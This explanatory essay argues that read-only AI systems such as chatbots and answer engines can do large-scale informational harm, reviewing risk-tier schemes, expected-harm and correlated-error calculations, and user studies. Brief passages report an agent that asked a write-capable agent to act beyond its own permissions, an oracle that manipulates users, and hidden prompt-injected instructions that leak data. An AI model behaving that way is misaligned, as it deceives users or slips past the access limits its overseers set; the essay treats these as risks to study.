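# Why AI systems that can only read and answer can still be high-stakes

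## What is a read-only AI system, and how could it do harm?

A read-only AI system can retrieve information and produce answers but cannot itself change files, accounts, machines or other systems. Examples include a chatbot that only replies to questions and the software that writes the AI summary above search results. Other AI systems have write access, which is permission to change data or systems, for example to edit a database, send a message or make a payment. People who grade AI systems by risk often start from this difference and tend to rate read-only systems as lowest or near-lowest risk.

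An AI system that can only read and answer may still answer a great many people, and some of them will believe it and act on what it says. Informational harm is harm that happens because someone believes or acts on what a system tells them. Researchers disagree about how much of it there is, and about whether it is a reason to rate a read-only system as higher-stakes.

### Reading, writing and tools

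A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software lets it call, such as a web search, a calculator or a program that sends email. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of about 177,000 tools that developers had published for AI systems, sorts them by their direct effect on the outside world. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something, whether by editing a file, sending a message or steering a drone. A read-only system can have perception and reasoning tools but no action tools.

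AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses meeting scheduling to illustrate the difference between read-only and write access. When a user asks when four colleagues are free on Thursday, a read-only assistant searches the calendars and replies that two o'clock would suit everyone, but the user has to send the invitation. An assistant with write access sends it. An intermediate version prepares the invitation and waits for the user to approve it. If the assistant misreads one of the calendars, the read-only version makes a bad suggestion, which the user may or may not notice, while the version with write access has already put the meeting in four people's calendars.

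Whether a system is read-only depends on how someone has set it up, not on how capable its model is. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has switched on a tool that gives it access. A read-only system can also work without close supervision, for example by running alone for an hour without changing anything. Stein treats autonomy, the extent to which a system carries on without further instructions, as separate from the tools it has.

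The simplest read-only AI system is a chatbot with no tools, which answers from what its model learned in training and cannot look anything up. Another kind of chatbot searches a company's own documents. Software fetches passages that seem relevant, and the model writes an answer from them, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, classifies this as a read-only system in a trusted environment. It also classifies deep-research tools, which run many web searches and write long reports on what they find, as read-only, but their environment is untrusted because anyone can put up a web page.

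The AI summary above search results draws on the same open web as a research report, but it is shorter and is shown to people who typed a search and may not have wanted a chatbot's opinion. This feature is an example of an answer engine, a service that responds to a question with a written answer instead of a list of links.

These four systems are nearly identical in what they can change, but they serve different audiences. A firm's document search may serve forty people who know the documents well, while a summary in a popular search engine goes to anyone who looks something up.

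### Terms for grading risk

To grade a system's risk, an assessor needs a threat model, which is an account of who or what would cause harm, by which steps, and to whom. In the calendar assistant's threat model, the assistant misreads an entry, nobody checks, and four people turn up at the wrong time. A risk tier is a level in a graded scheme, usually with its own set of precautions. A tier is access-based if it depends mainly on which tools a system has and whether it can write as well as read. Stanford, for instance, lists being able only to search, retrieve, summarise and cite as one of the marks of its low-risk level.

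Tiers can also be based on a model's capabilities. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, commit to defining measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

A deployment threshold is a stated condition that triggers extra safeguards or blocks release when a system meets it. Under the EU code, a company may bring a model to market only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold the model, restrict it or add protections, and then reassess the risks. Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless safeguards are added. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, which a model could in principle reach through conversation alone.

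Arguments about read-only systems often refer to a system's reach, the number of people who receive its answers in a given period. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research service, define reach slightly more narrowly, as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. They would count users who send the model more than a set number of requests in a period such as a month. They exclude people who merely come across AI-written text, because otherwise every internet user would be within reach of every major model and the figure would be useless to a regulator.

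The other quantity is the persuasion effect, which is the average change in attitude that an exchange causes, measured against a comparison group and usually expressed in points on a 100-point scale. Google DeepMind uses the standard method, in which researchers record each participant's attitude, randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups that interact with an AI model, and then record the attitude again. If people who talked to the model moved nine points towards a policy and the comparison group moved two, the persuasion effect is seven points. Because this is an average, it could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely. It also does not measure whether anyone acted on their change in attitude.

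### Three routes from an answer to harm

The most familiar way a read-only system can do harm is by giving a false answer that someone believes. For example, a person asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, gets a confident but wrong yes, and takes them. This can happen without anyone intending harm. It depends on the answer being wrong, the person trusting it, and the subject being one where a mistake could cause harm.

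An answer can also do harm by steering a choice, even if everything it says is true. It can leave out the cheaper product, or give one side of a dispute its best arguments and the other side its worst. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever someone raises the subject. Some steering is manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons and evidence. Manipulation and legitimate influence are hard to tell apart in practice, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, notes that researchers disagree about how to do it. Slant without a manipulative purpose is even harder to classify, because a model can pick up a bias in training that its developer neither intended nor noticed.

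A read-only system can also do harm by giving dangerous know-how to someone who wants it. If it explains to a would-be poisoner how to make a poison, somebody else is harmed because the answer is correct. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

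A remedy for one of these routes to harm may do nothing for another, so it helps to distinguish them. Making a system more accurate reduces the harm from false answers, but it does little to reduce slant and makes any recipe for poison the system gives more dangerous.

They also depend on scale to different degrees. A false answer about medicines can kill the one person who relies on it, but false and slanted answers become a problem for a whole society only if they reach many people. Know-how may need only one user to do harm on that scale. A system with more users is more likely to have one who would misuse it, but the size of the harm depends on what that user goes on to do. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, deals with this by treating each reply as a policy towards everyone who might send the same message. Under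 this approach, some requests are dangerous enough that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others. Others are fine to answer even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do so little with the answer.

Another consideration is marginal risk, the harm a system adds beyond what would have happened without it, for example if people had used ordinary search. Anthropic gives the example of someone asking which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so a plain warning about what to keep apart adds very little risk. But Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas, even though the user might find those elsewhere too.

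Read-only systems can also leak private data. For example, an attacker may hide instructions in a document to make a system that reads it reveal sensitive information. This differs from informational harm because the damage comes from exposure, whether or not anyone believes the answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also lists loss of privacy separately from misinformation.

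### The claim and its opposite

A read-only AI system with a very large audience can do serious cumulative harm through ordinary use, without anyone intending it, even if most of its answers are right and most of its users are sensible. A sufficiently capable one can also do grave harm by giving dangerous know-how to a single user who wants it. The absence of write access alone is therefore not enough to put a system in the lowest tier.

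Röttger and colleagues describe how an AI system could do harm by reaching a large audience. Chat assistants influence what information their users see and how it is framed, which can gradually affect what each user knows and believes. One conversation with a biased model may be inconsequential, but across millions of users the small effects may add up to a shift in what a society takes to be true. A widely used model could have this effect even if it isn't especially advanced. Anthropic has a similar concern about its own product, Claude. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its views could have an "outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same.

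This version does not imply that the firm's document search with its forty users is dangerous, or that chatbots can talk anyone into anything. Röttger and colleagues judge that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", and that the harms of wide use are probably milder than those that might come from the most advanced capabilities. They are concerned about wide use because its harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", while the probability of catastrophic harms is disputed.

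The opposing claim is that an answer can affect the world only if a person decides to act on it. The user can doubt the answer, look it up, ask somebody else or do nothing, and a read-only system cannot bypass them. AWS defines its lowest level, "No Agency", as one where the system provides information and recommendations but cannot change anything without explicit human action. Stein makes the same point about AI systems that err or pursue the wrong goals. With only reasoning tools, they can deceive users but cannot act themselves. With action tools, systems already in use have deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients. Stein estimates from downloads that action tools rose from 27% of all tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, so anyone with limited time for oversight has a fair argument for spending it on those tools.

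Anthropic treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Both may have done wrong, but the one who broke in is more to blame. That seems right about blame, but the comparison is less useful for judging risk. Anyone who wants fewer burglaries has reason to care about the class too, particularly if it has a million pupils. And when the user wants to do harm, there is no protection in the fact that a human has to act on the system's answer.

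When an answer is false or slanted, the user's decision whether to act on it gives some protection, but people disagree about how much. The user with the calendar can check the suggestion at a glance, and will probably hear from a colleague if it is wrong. The user with the two medicines asked because they did not know, and may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one without asking a pharmacist.

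## Why do many risk schemes put read-only systems in the lowest tier?

Most published schemes for grading AI agents come from people who protect an organisation's computers and data. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in several steps, choosing tools as it goes. Security teams already decide which employees and programs may change which records, and the newer schemes apply the same practice to AI. But the schemes differ in how much weight they give to access, and some do not put read-only systems in the lowest tier.

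### How four schemes use access

AWS's matrix depends most on access. Its four levels, called scopes, rise with agency, meaning the actions a system may take, and with autonomy. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, the post that launched the matrix, distinguishes agency from autonomy, but the two rise together in the matrix. A read-only meeting assistant is in Scope 1, one that waits for approval before acting is in Scope 2, and one that sends invitations itself is in Scope 3. A Scope 4 system can start without a request.

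AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, a guide for public bodies and regulated organisations, puts Scope 1 systems in the lowest tier. It explains that they still need governance, but "risk is limited because the system can't take direct action". In borderline cases, a system belongs in Scope 3 or higher if it can make any change without a person approving that particular change.

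Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised in May 2026, gives access a smaller role. It has no overall tiers, and organisations instead estimate how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. One of the five factors that affect severity is whether the agent can write as well as read. IMDA gives the example of an agent that can only read a database and so cannot affect it. The other four factors are how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent sees sensitive data, whether it reaches outside systems, and whether its changes are easy to undo. A read-only agent in a hospital could therefore still be judged high-risk.

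IMDA also describes how the company Dayos graded the work of its own IT help desk. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The lowest tier, about 60% of requests, includes password resets, which an agent handles without an engineer. A password reset changes data in a system, but it is in the lowest tier because a mistake does little damage and is easy to correct.

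The NIST grid lists document search and deep research as read-only. Its other two columns are constrained write access, such as use of a web browser, and full write access, such as control of a whole computer. NIST attaches no risk level to any of the columns, though readers could easily infer that they run from least to most dangerous. It says the grid might help in building a risk scheme. Experts at its workshop also suggested classifying tools by the severity of possible harm, by reversibility or by how easily someone can monitor them, and some wanted to combine several of these approaches.

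Stanford's *Know Your Risks* treats being read-only as just one mark of a low-risk system. Such a system also serves internal purposes, handles only low-risk data, has no effect on legal or compliance outcomes, and is not exposed to anyone outside the university. The high tier includes medical diagnosis aids that handle sensitive data, even though an aid that only advises a doctor changes nothing itself. Stanford also classifies every system by its audience. Admissions chatbots and patient-triage assistants count as external-facing, a category for which it warns that "Hallucinations become a liability" (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). It requires these systems to have output filters, a notice that the user is dealing with AI, and a named person on call for incidents.

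Critics in the security field also object to grading on a single axis. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Huang (2025) argues that "No Agency" is the wrong name for Scope 1 because a read-only system still decides what to search, which sources to use and how to present the results. Huang also criticizes AWS for not separating what a system can change from how independently it works. A program that reads continuously without supervision poses different risks from one that proposes edits for approval.

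Huang's alternative gives a system 1 point if it can only read, 2 if it can only write and 3 if it can do both, then multiplies the points by 1, 2 or 3 depending on how independent the system is. A read-only system can therefore score at most 3 out of 9, however many people rely on it. Huang also advises organisations to consider the business impact of errors, but the formula doesn't include this.

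### The case for grading by access

Permissions limit the damage a system can do, however the model behaves. Suppose a database assistant uses an account that can only read. The assistant may misunderstand a request, obey instructions an attacker hid in a document, or pursue an aim its developer didn't intend. In each case, the database rejects any attempt to change a record. An assessor can therefore check the account's permissions instead of predicting the model's behavior, which is much harder.

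The limit has to be enforced outside the model, because a model can ignore a written instruction not to delete anything. AWS recommends using the software that manages accounts, which can restrict the functions an agent calls, the data it reaches and the hours at which it works. An administrator can also set a limit for a whole account that no agent can override. IMDA likewise wants organisations to enforce human approval in the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt.

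Security teams can also control access directly. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy head of information security at Anthropic, recommends that organisations worried about an agent deleting the production database remove the delete function from its tools. Clinton adds that this is less reliable for agents with a browser or a command line, since those offer other ways to delete things.

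In one of Clinton's examples, permissions still limited an agent after its behaviour changed. An Anthropic agent helped staff respond to security incidents. It could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents, but it couldn't edit code. In November 2025 the team moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any engineer had arrived, the agent found the cause and asked another agent, which could write code, to produce a fix. It had never done this before. A person still reviewed the fix before it went live, because that step didn't depend on the first agent's decisions. Clinton concludes that organisations should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on their beliefs about the model's capabilities.

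Engineers can also check whether a change is reversible by making it in a test copy, undoing it and seeing whether everything is as it was. They have no comparable test for whether an answer has misled someone.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) reports that AI agents carried out multi-stage attacks in 2026 without significant human involvement, which shows why access matters. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance with agencies in four other countries (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies tell organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to start them on low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

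This advice is sound for people deciding whether to connect a system to their own organisation's records. When they consider the risks of read access, they think mainly of leaks. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) associates read access mainly with exfiltration (data getting out), and write access with persistence (an attacker gaining a lasting foothold) and impersonation. Huang likewise lists leaks, privacy breaches and reconnaissance by attackers as the main risks of read-only agents. A user believing a wrong answer is not a security breach, so a security team could follow these lists carefully and never consider that risk.

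### Tool AI and oracles

The idea that an AI is safer if it only informs people is older than today's chatbots. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. In Karnofsky's account, both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given their data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and the user decides what to do.

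Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky accepted that a very advanced tool might misinterpret a question and put the wrong option first, but he argued that it would have no reason to trick anyone because it would have no overarching aim of its own.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and they argue that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky thought researchers discussing oracles had assumed that an oracle would be an agent trapped in a box, with goals it would pursue through its answers. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* allows an oracle to be either a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only by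 answering, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of one chapter.

If a read-only system is an agent, it may choose its answers for their effect on the reader. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay in the same debate, gives the example of an oracle that manipulates its users into asking easy, useless questions. The essay also notes that people could misuse even a perfectly safe oracle.

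This dispute was largely about whether a machine much more capable than any that existed then would set out to deceive people. An answer engine can mislead people without meaning to, so Karnofsky's argument against deliberate trickery doesn't settle whether such a system is low-risk. His argument also assumed that the user could see the options and the reasoning behind them. A driver sees the whole route and soon finds out if a road is closed, but someone who asks a medical question may see a single conclusion and may not find out for years that it was wrong.

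### What has to be true for read-only to mean low risk

Classifying a system as low risk because it is read-only depends on four assumptions: the reader independently checks the answer, any harm falls on the connected system, harm can sensibly be judged one deployment at a time without adding it up over all users, and a wrong answer can be taken back.

These assumptions are roughly right for the firm's document search, which has forty users. The staff know the documents, most of the harm from a mistake falls on the firm, few people see the mistake, and someone can send them a correction. Most of the schemes were written for settings like this one. The assumptions hold much less well for a public answer engine.

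A reader can independently check a system's answer only if they have information the system lacks or consult a source it didn't use. Even a reader who could check may not, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without much scrutiny. IMDA considers this a bigger concern as agents become more capable. It advises organisations to monitor how often human approvers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves every request within two seconds probably isn't reviewing them.

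Similarly, AWS lists keeping human oversight effective among the main security challenges for Scope 2. It lists nothing like this for Scope 1, even though a person still turns the system's advice into action. An organisation that followed the matrix would therefore work to keep human oversight effective in Scope 2 but assume it was effective in Scope 1.

Skilled users can fail to catch mistakes too. Liu and colleagues cite a controlled study by Perry and colleagues in which software developers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code, while believing it was more secure. Users can therefore be worse off for having received an answer even when they have the expertise and every opportunity to judge it. The study doesn't show that people would overlook a wrong meeting time, since security flaws are easy to miss.

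The assumption that harm falls on the connected system is also doubtful. IMDA's point about the database is correct, but harm can occur outside it. If an agent reports a made-up stock figure, the records are intact, but a manager who believes the figure may order far too much. IMDA itself uses an invented stock figure to illustrate how one mistake can spread through later steps.

Huang describes a fraud-detection agent that checks millions of transactions a day and can only flag suspicious ones for staff to review. Huang considers it inherently lower-risk than one with write access. This comparison also leaves out what staff do with the flags. If they trust a false flag and freeze an innocent customer's account, the customer is harmed as much as if the agent had frozen it.

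The reader of an answer can also be another AI agent. Anthropic's incident agent couldn't edit code, so it asked an agent that could. It could post messages, so it wasn't strictly read-only, but a read-only system whose answers went straight to the second agent could have had the same effect. A system's permissions limit what it does directly, but the recipient of its answers may have quite different permissions.

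AWS says that security failures in ordinary chat applications have limited scope because a compromised exchange affects only that request and response, not other users. This is reasonable if an attacker has hijacked one conversation, but a flaw in the model can affect everyone who asks a similar question, even without an attacker. An organisation that reviews only its own deployment will see only its share of the harm.

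A flawed read-only system and a flawed agent with write access both repeat their mistakes across users, and with the same number of users the agent will usually do more damage. Adding up harm over users therefore does not by itself make read-only systems more dangerous. But ranking them below agents becomes unreliable when the numbers of users are very different, for example if an assessor compares a booking agent that six people use with an answer engine that millions use.

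A security scheme can keep read-only status from outweighing everything else. Liu and colleagues score agents from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. "Read-only or advisory" gets a 1 for action authority, but a public-facing system gets a 3 for blast radius, their term for the scale of potential harm. Suppose a public answer service scores 1 on everything except blast radius. Its average is 14 divided by 12, or about 1.17, well below the 1.5 needed to leave the low tier. They still put it in the high tier, because a 3 on any dimension is enough. This rule ensures that averaging can't hide one serious risk. It is blunt, since a little-used chatbot on a town council's website gets the same 3 as a national search engine.

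The remaining assumption is that a wrong answer can be taken back. IMDA considers reversibility only where an agent can modify data or systems, so it doesn't consider whether a read-only agent's mistakes can be undone. Correcting the model doesn't help people who have already read the wrong answer, and the company often can't know which of them acted on it, so a wrong answer may be much harder to put right than a mistaken password reset.

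The schemes do account for this problem when the words are in an email. IMDA contrasts meetings, which an agent can easily reschedule, with emails to people outside the organisation. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a research paper on AI agents, assigns a risk tier to each use of a tool, from R0 for read-only searches to R2 for emails to outsiders. If an agent emails a patient to say that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't, that is R2. If a chatbot tells the patient the same thing in reply to a question, the only tool it has used is a search, which is R0.

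## How does an answer turn into harm, and what does scale add?

A chatbot might wrongly tell a patient that two medicines are safe together. This answer harms the patient only if they see it, accept it, and therefore take both medicines instead of calling a pharmacist, and the combination then hurts them.

### The expected-harm formula

Multiplying the steps gives the expected harm, which is the average harm if the same situation came up many times:

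H = N × e × a × d × L

N is the system's reach, e is the share of answers that are wrong or slanted, a is the share of people who accept such an answer, and d is the share of those people whose decision changes as a result. L is the average loss when a decision changes, in money, days of illness or any other unit.

Suppose ten million people ask an answer engine which of two washing machines is cheaper to run. If 5% of the answers are wrong, 500,000 people get a wrong one. If 80% of them believe it, and one in ten of the believers buys the wrong machine because of it, 40,000 people make a bad purchase. If each of them loses £20, the total loss is £800,000. At the same rates, the firm's document search, which has forty users, would cause an expected loss of £3.20. These numbers are invented.

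Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) made a similar calculation for social media in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They used experiments to estimate how much 13,206 vaccine-related links changed people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then weighted each link's effect by its views. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but unflagged sceptical posts did more harm overall because far more people saw them. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news summary of the paper, the flagged posts lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while the unflagged posts lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The unflagged posts included factual but slanted articles from mainstream newspapers. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, Allen gives a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate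 that about three million more people might have got vaccinated without this content. That figure depends on people acting on their stated intentions.

### Which factors can researchers measure?

A company that runs an answer engine can count its users and estimate e by asking the system questions with known answers, but that estimate may not hold for real users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three models, including GPT-4o, on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Some used one of the models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

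In conversation with these people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. The users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. An assessor who tested the models only on their own would have missed most of these failures. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but only a test with users could show whether that helps.

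Researchers have measured how often people accept a chatbot's answers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which more than 1,300 participants solved reasoning puzzles. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw reports that in the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. They were hardly better than chance at telling which advice to reject.

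But whether people accept an AI system's advice also depends on the situation. Participants overrode wrong advice far more often when Shaw and Nave rewarded accuracy and gave immediate feedback. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites another experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was poor. Rejecting poorly justified advice gives people some protection against bad arguments, but less against a wrong answer that sounds well reasoned.

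Whether people act on an answer is harder to measure. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 UK residents who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the model's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group. People were about as willing to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. These are self-reports, and some people might have done the same thing without the advice.

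An assessor also can't estimate d from changes in belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with AI models can change political attitudes. But in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that the models and prompts that most increased support for a petition also got the most people to sign it. They compared only 15 combinations in one study and eight in another, so they could have missed a weak relationship. They also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mainly among people who already did. An answer can therefore change a decision without changing a belief, which the chain doesn't allow for.

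The size of the loss is mostly a guess. A missed diagnosis may do one person no harm and kill another, so the loss is harder to estimate than the loss from buying a bad washing machine. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting difference in well-being between people who got personal advice and people who talked about hobbies. But they had filtered out potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the model's messages, so their result is about ordinary advice and is little evidence of how much harm bad advice does.

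Multiplying an accurate acceptance rate by an accurate average loss can still give the wrong estimate of harm if the two were measured on different people. Suppose half of an answer engine's users know the subject, accept 10% of wrong answers and lose nothing by it. The other half are beginners who accept 90% and lose £100 each time. The average acceptance rate is 50% and the average loss is £50, which multiply to £25 per wrong answer. The true average is £45, because the users who accept wrong answers most often also lose the most from them.

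### What would people have done otherwise?

The washing-machine calculation counts every bad purchase as the answer engine's fault. But some of those buyers would have chosen the wrong machine after an ordinary search. To find the marginal risk, an assessor has to subtract this baseline:

Marginal harm = N × (average loss per person with the system − average loss per person without it)

If the answer engine misleads 5% of ten million people and ordinary search would have misled 4%, the engine misleads 500,000 people, which is 100,000 more than search would have. If search would have misled 7%, the engine reduces the number misled by 200,000. Correct answers also reduce the average loss with the system, and if they prevent more loss than the wrong answers cause, the marginal harm is negative.

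*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for making this kind of comparison with models that anyone can download. As *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises it, an assessor identifies a threat, works out the risk and defences that exist without the new models, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. *Sociotechnical Implications* applies the same idea to search, where an AI system should be compared with existing web search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against such baselines.

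Studies that compare chatbots with internet search often have reassuring results. The UK AI Security Institute found that people who researched political topics with a chatbot gained almost exactly as much knowledge as people who used internet search, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found broadly similar learning from ChatGPT and Google in two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety.

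In Shaw and Nave's results, accuracy on the puzzles rose 25 percentage points above the baseline when the chatbot was right and fell 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. By these figures, a chatbot would lower overall accuracy only if it was wrong more than 62.5% of the time. But this treats every puzzle as equally important. If losing a correct answer did ten times as much harm as gaining one did good, the break-even error rate would be about 14%.

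Other comparisons favour people who didn't use AI. In Bean and colleagues' study, people without the AI models were better at naming relevant conditions and about as good at deciding whether to seek care. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars, using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. On four routine pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the AI group took about half as long. The researchers chose the fifth pair because the tool tended to get it wrong. On that pair, 93% of the search-engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group. In a second experiment, marking doubtful figures in red raised accuracy on a similar question from 26% to over 50%. The models are old, and a question chosen to cause failure can't show how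 often failures occur, but the results do show that an AI tool can be as accurate as search on most questions and much less accurate on a few.

The baseline also changes over time. If assessors compare each new model only with the previous one, ten releases could each look nearly harmless because each misleads only 50,000 more people than the last, though the total increase is 500,000. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as people stop using the older alternative.

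### Why the average is not enough

Suppose ten million people ask an answer engine the same question, each has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer, and all of them believe what they read. On average, the engine misleads 500,000 people. It could be misleading about that many every time, or it could have a 5% chance of misleading all ten million and otherwise mislead no one.

To tell these apart, an assessor needs the variance, a measure of how widely the outcome spreads around its average. If each misled person counts as 1 and everyone else as 0, one person's result has variance σ² = e(1 − e) = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The share of users misled is the sum of all N results divided by N.

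The variance of a sum is the variance of each result plus the covariance of every ordered pair, meaning the extent to which the two vary together. There are N results with variance σ², and N(N − 1) ordered pairs with covariance ρσ². The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's error makes another's no more likely, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so:

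Variance of the share misled = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

If errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only σ²/N remains. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance, a typical distance from the average) is then about 700 people, so the engine will almost certainly mislead close to 500,000.

If everyone gets the same answer, ρ is 1 and the variance is σ², however many people ask. The engine has a 95% chance of misleading nobody and a 5% chance of misleading all ten million. The average is still 500,000 people misled, but the worst case is twenty times that.

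With a correlation (ρ) of only 0.01 between errors, the standard deviation of the number of people misled is about 218,000, roughly 300 times what it is when errors are independent. Adding users hardly reduces the variation in the share misled, because the term containing ρ doesn't shrink as N grows.

Real systems fall between the extremes. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a model in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, most of the people who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the task's instructions, while those who rephrased the instructions got the right answer. Different models can also make the same mistakes, which makes errors more correlated across a whole population.

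Even a small risk per question adds up, because an answer engine handles a great many questions. If each question has one shared answer with a 5% chance of misleading everyone who asks, the chance of at least one such failure over 100 unrelated questions is more than 99%.

Correlated errors increase the expected harm when total losses grow faster than the number of people misled. If wrong answers send people to hospital unnecessarily, for example, the hospitals may cope with 500,000 visits but not with ten million, and patients who never used the answer engine would wait longer for treatment. Correlation doesn't change the expected harm if each person loses the same amount however many others are misled. A shared error is also easier to notice than scattered ones, and a single correction can protect everyone who asks later.

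### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some answers can change what they describe because people act on them. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues described such cases mathematically for machine learning and called them performative prediction. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*.

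Later economists showed that forecasters can account for the effect of their own forecasts. Suppose a service forecasts how full a road will be, from 0 for empty to 1 for full, and drivers react so that the actual level is 0.9 − 0.6 × the forecast. A forecast of 0.2 attracts drivers and produces a level of 0.78. A forecast of 0.78 deters them and produces about 0.43. But a forecast of 0.5625 comes true, because it produces a level of 0.5625. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that at least one such self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

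The service could also reach this point by trial and error, using each day's traffic as the next day's forecast. The forecasts would swing from 0.2 to 0.78, then to 0.43 and 0.64, before settling near 0.56. If drivers reacted more strongly, the swings could grow instead. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeatedly retraining a model on data it has influenced leads to a stable model if the world's response is weak enough and certain other conditions hold.

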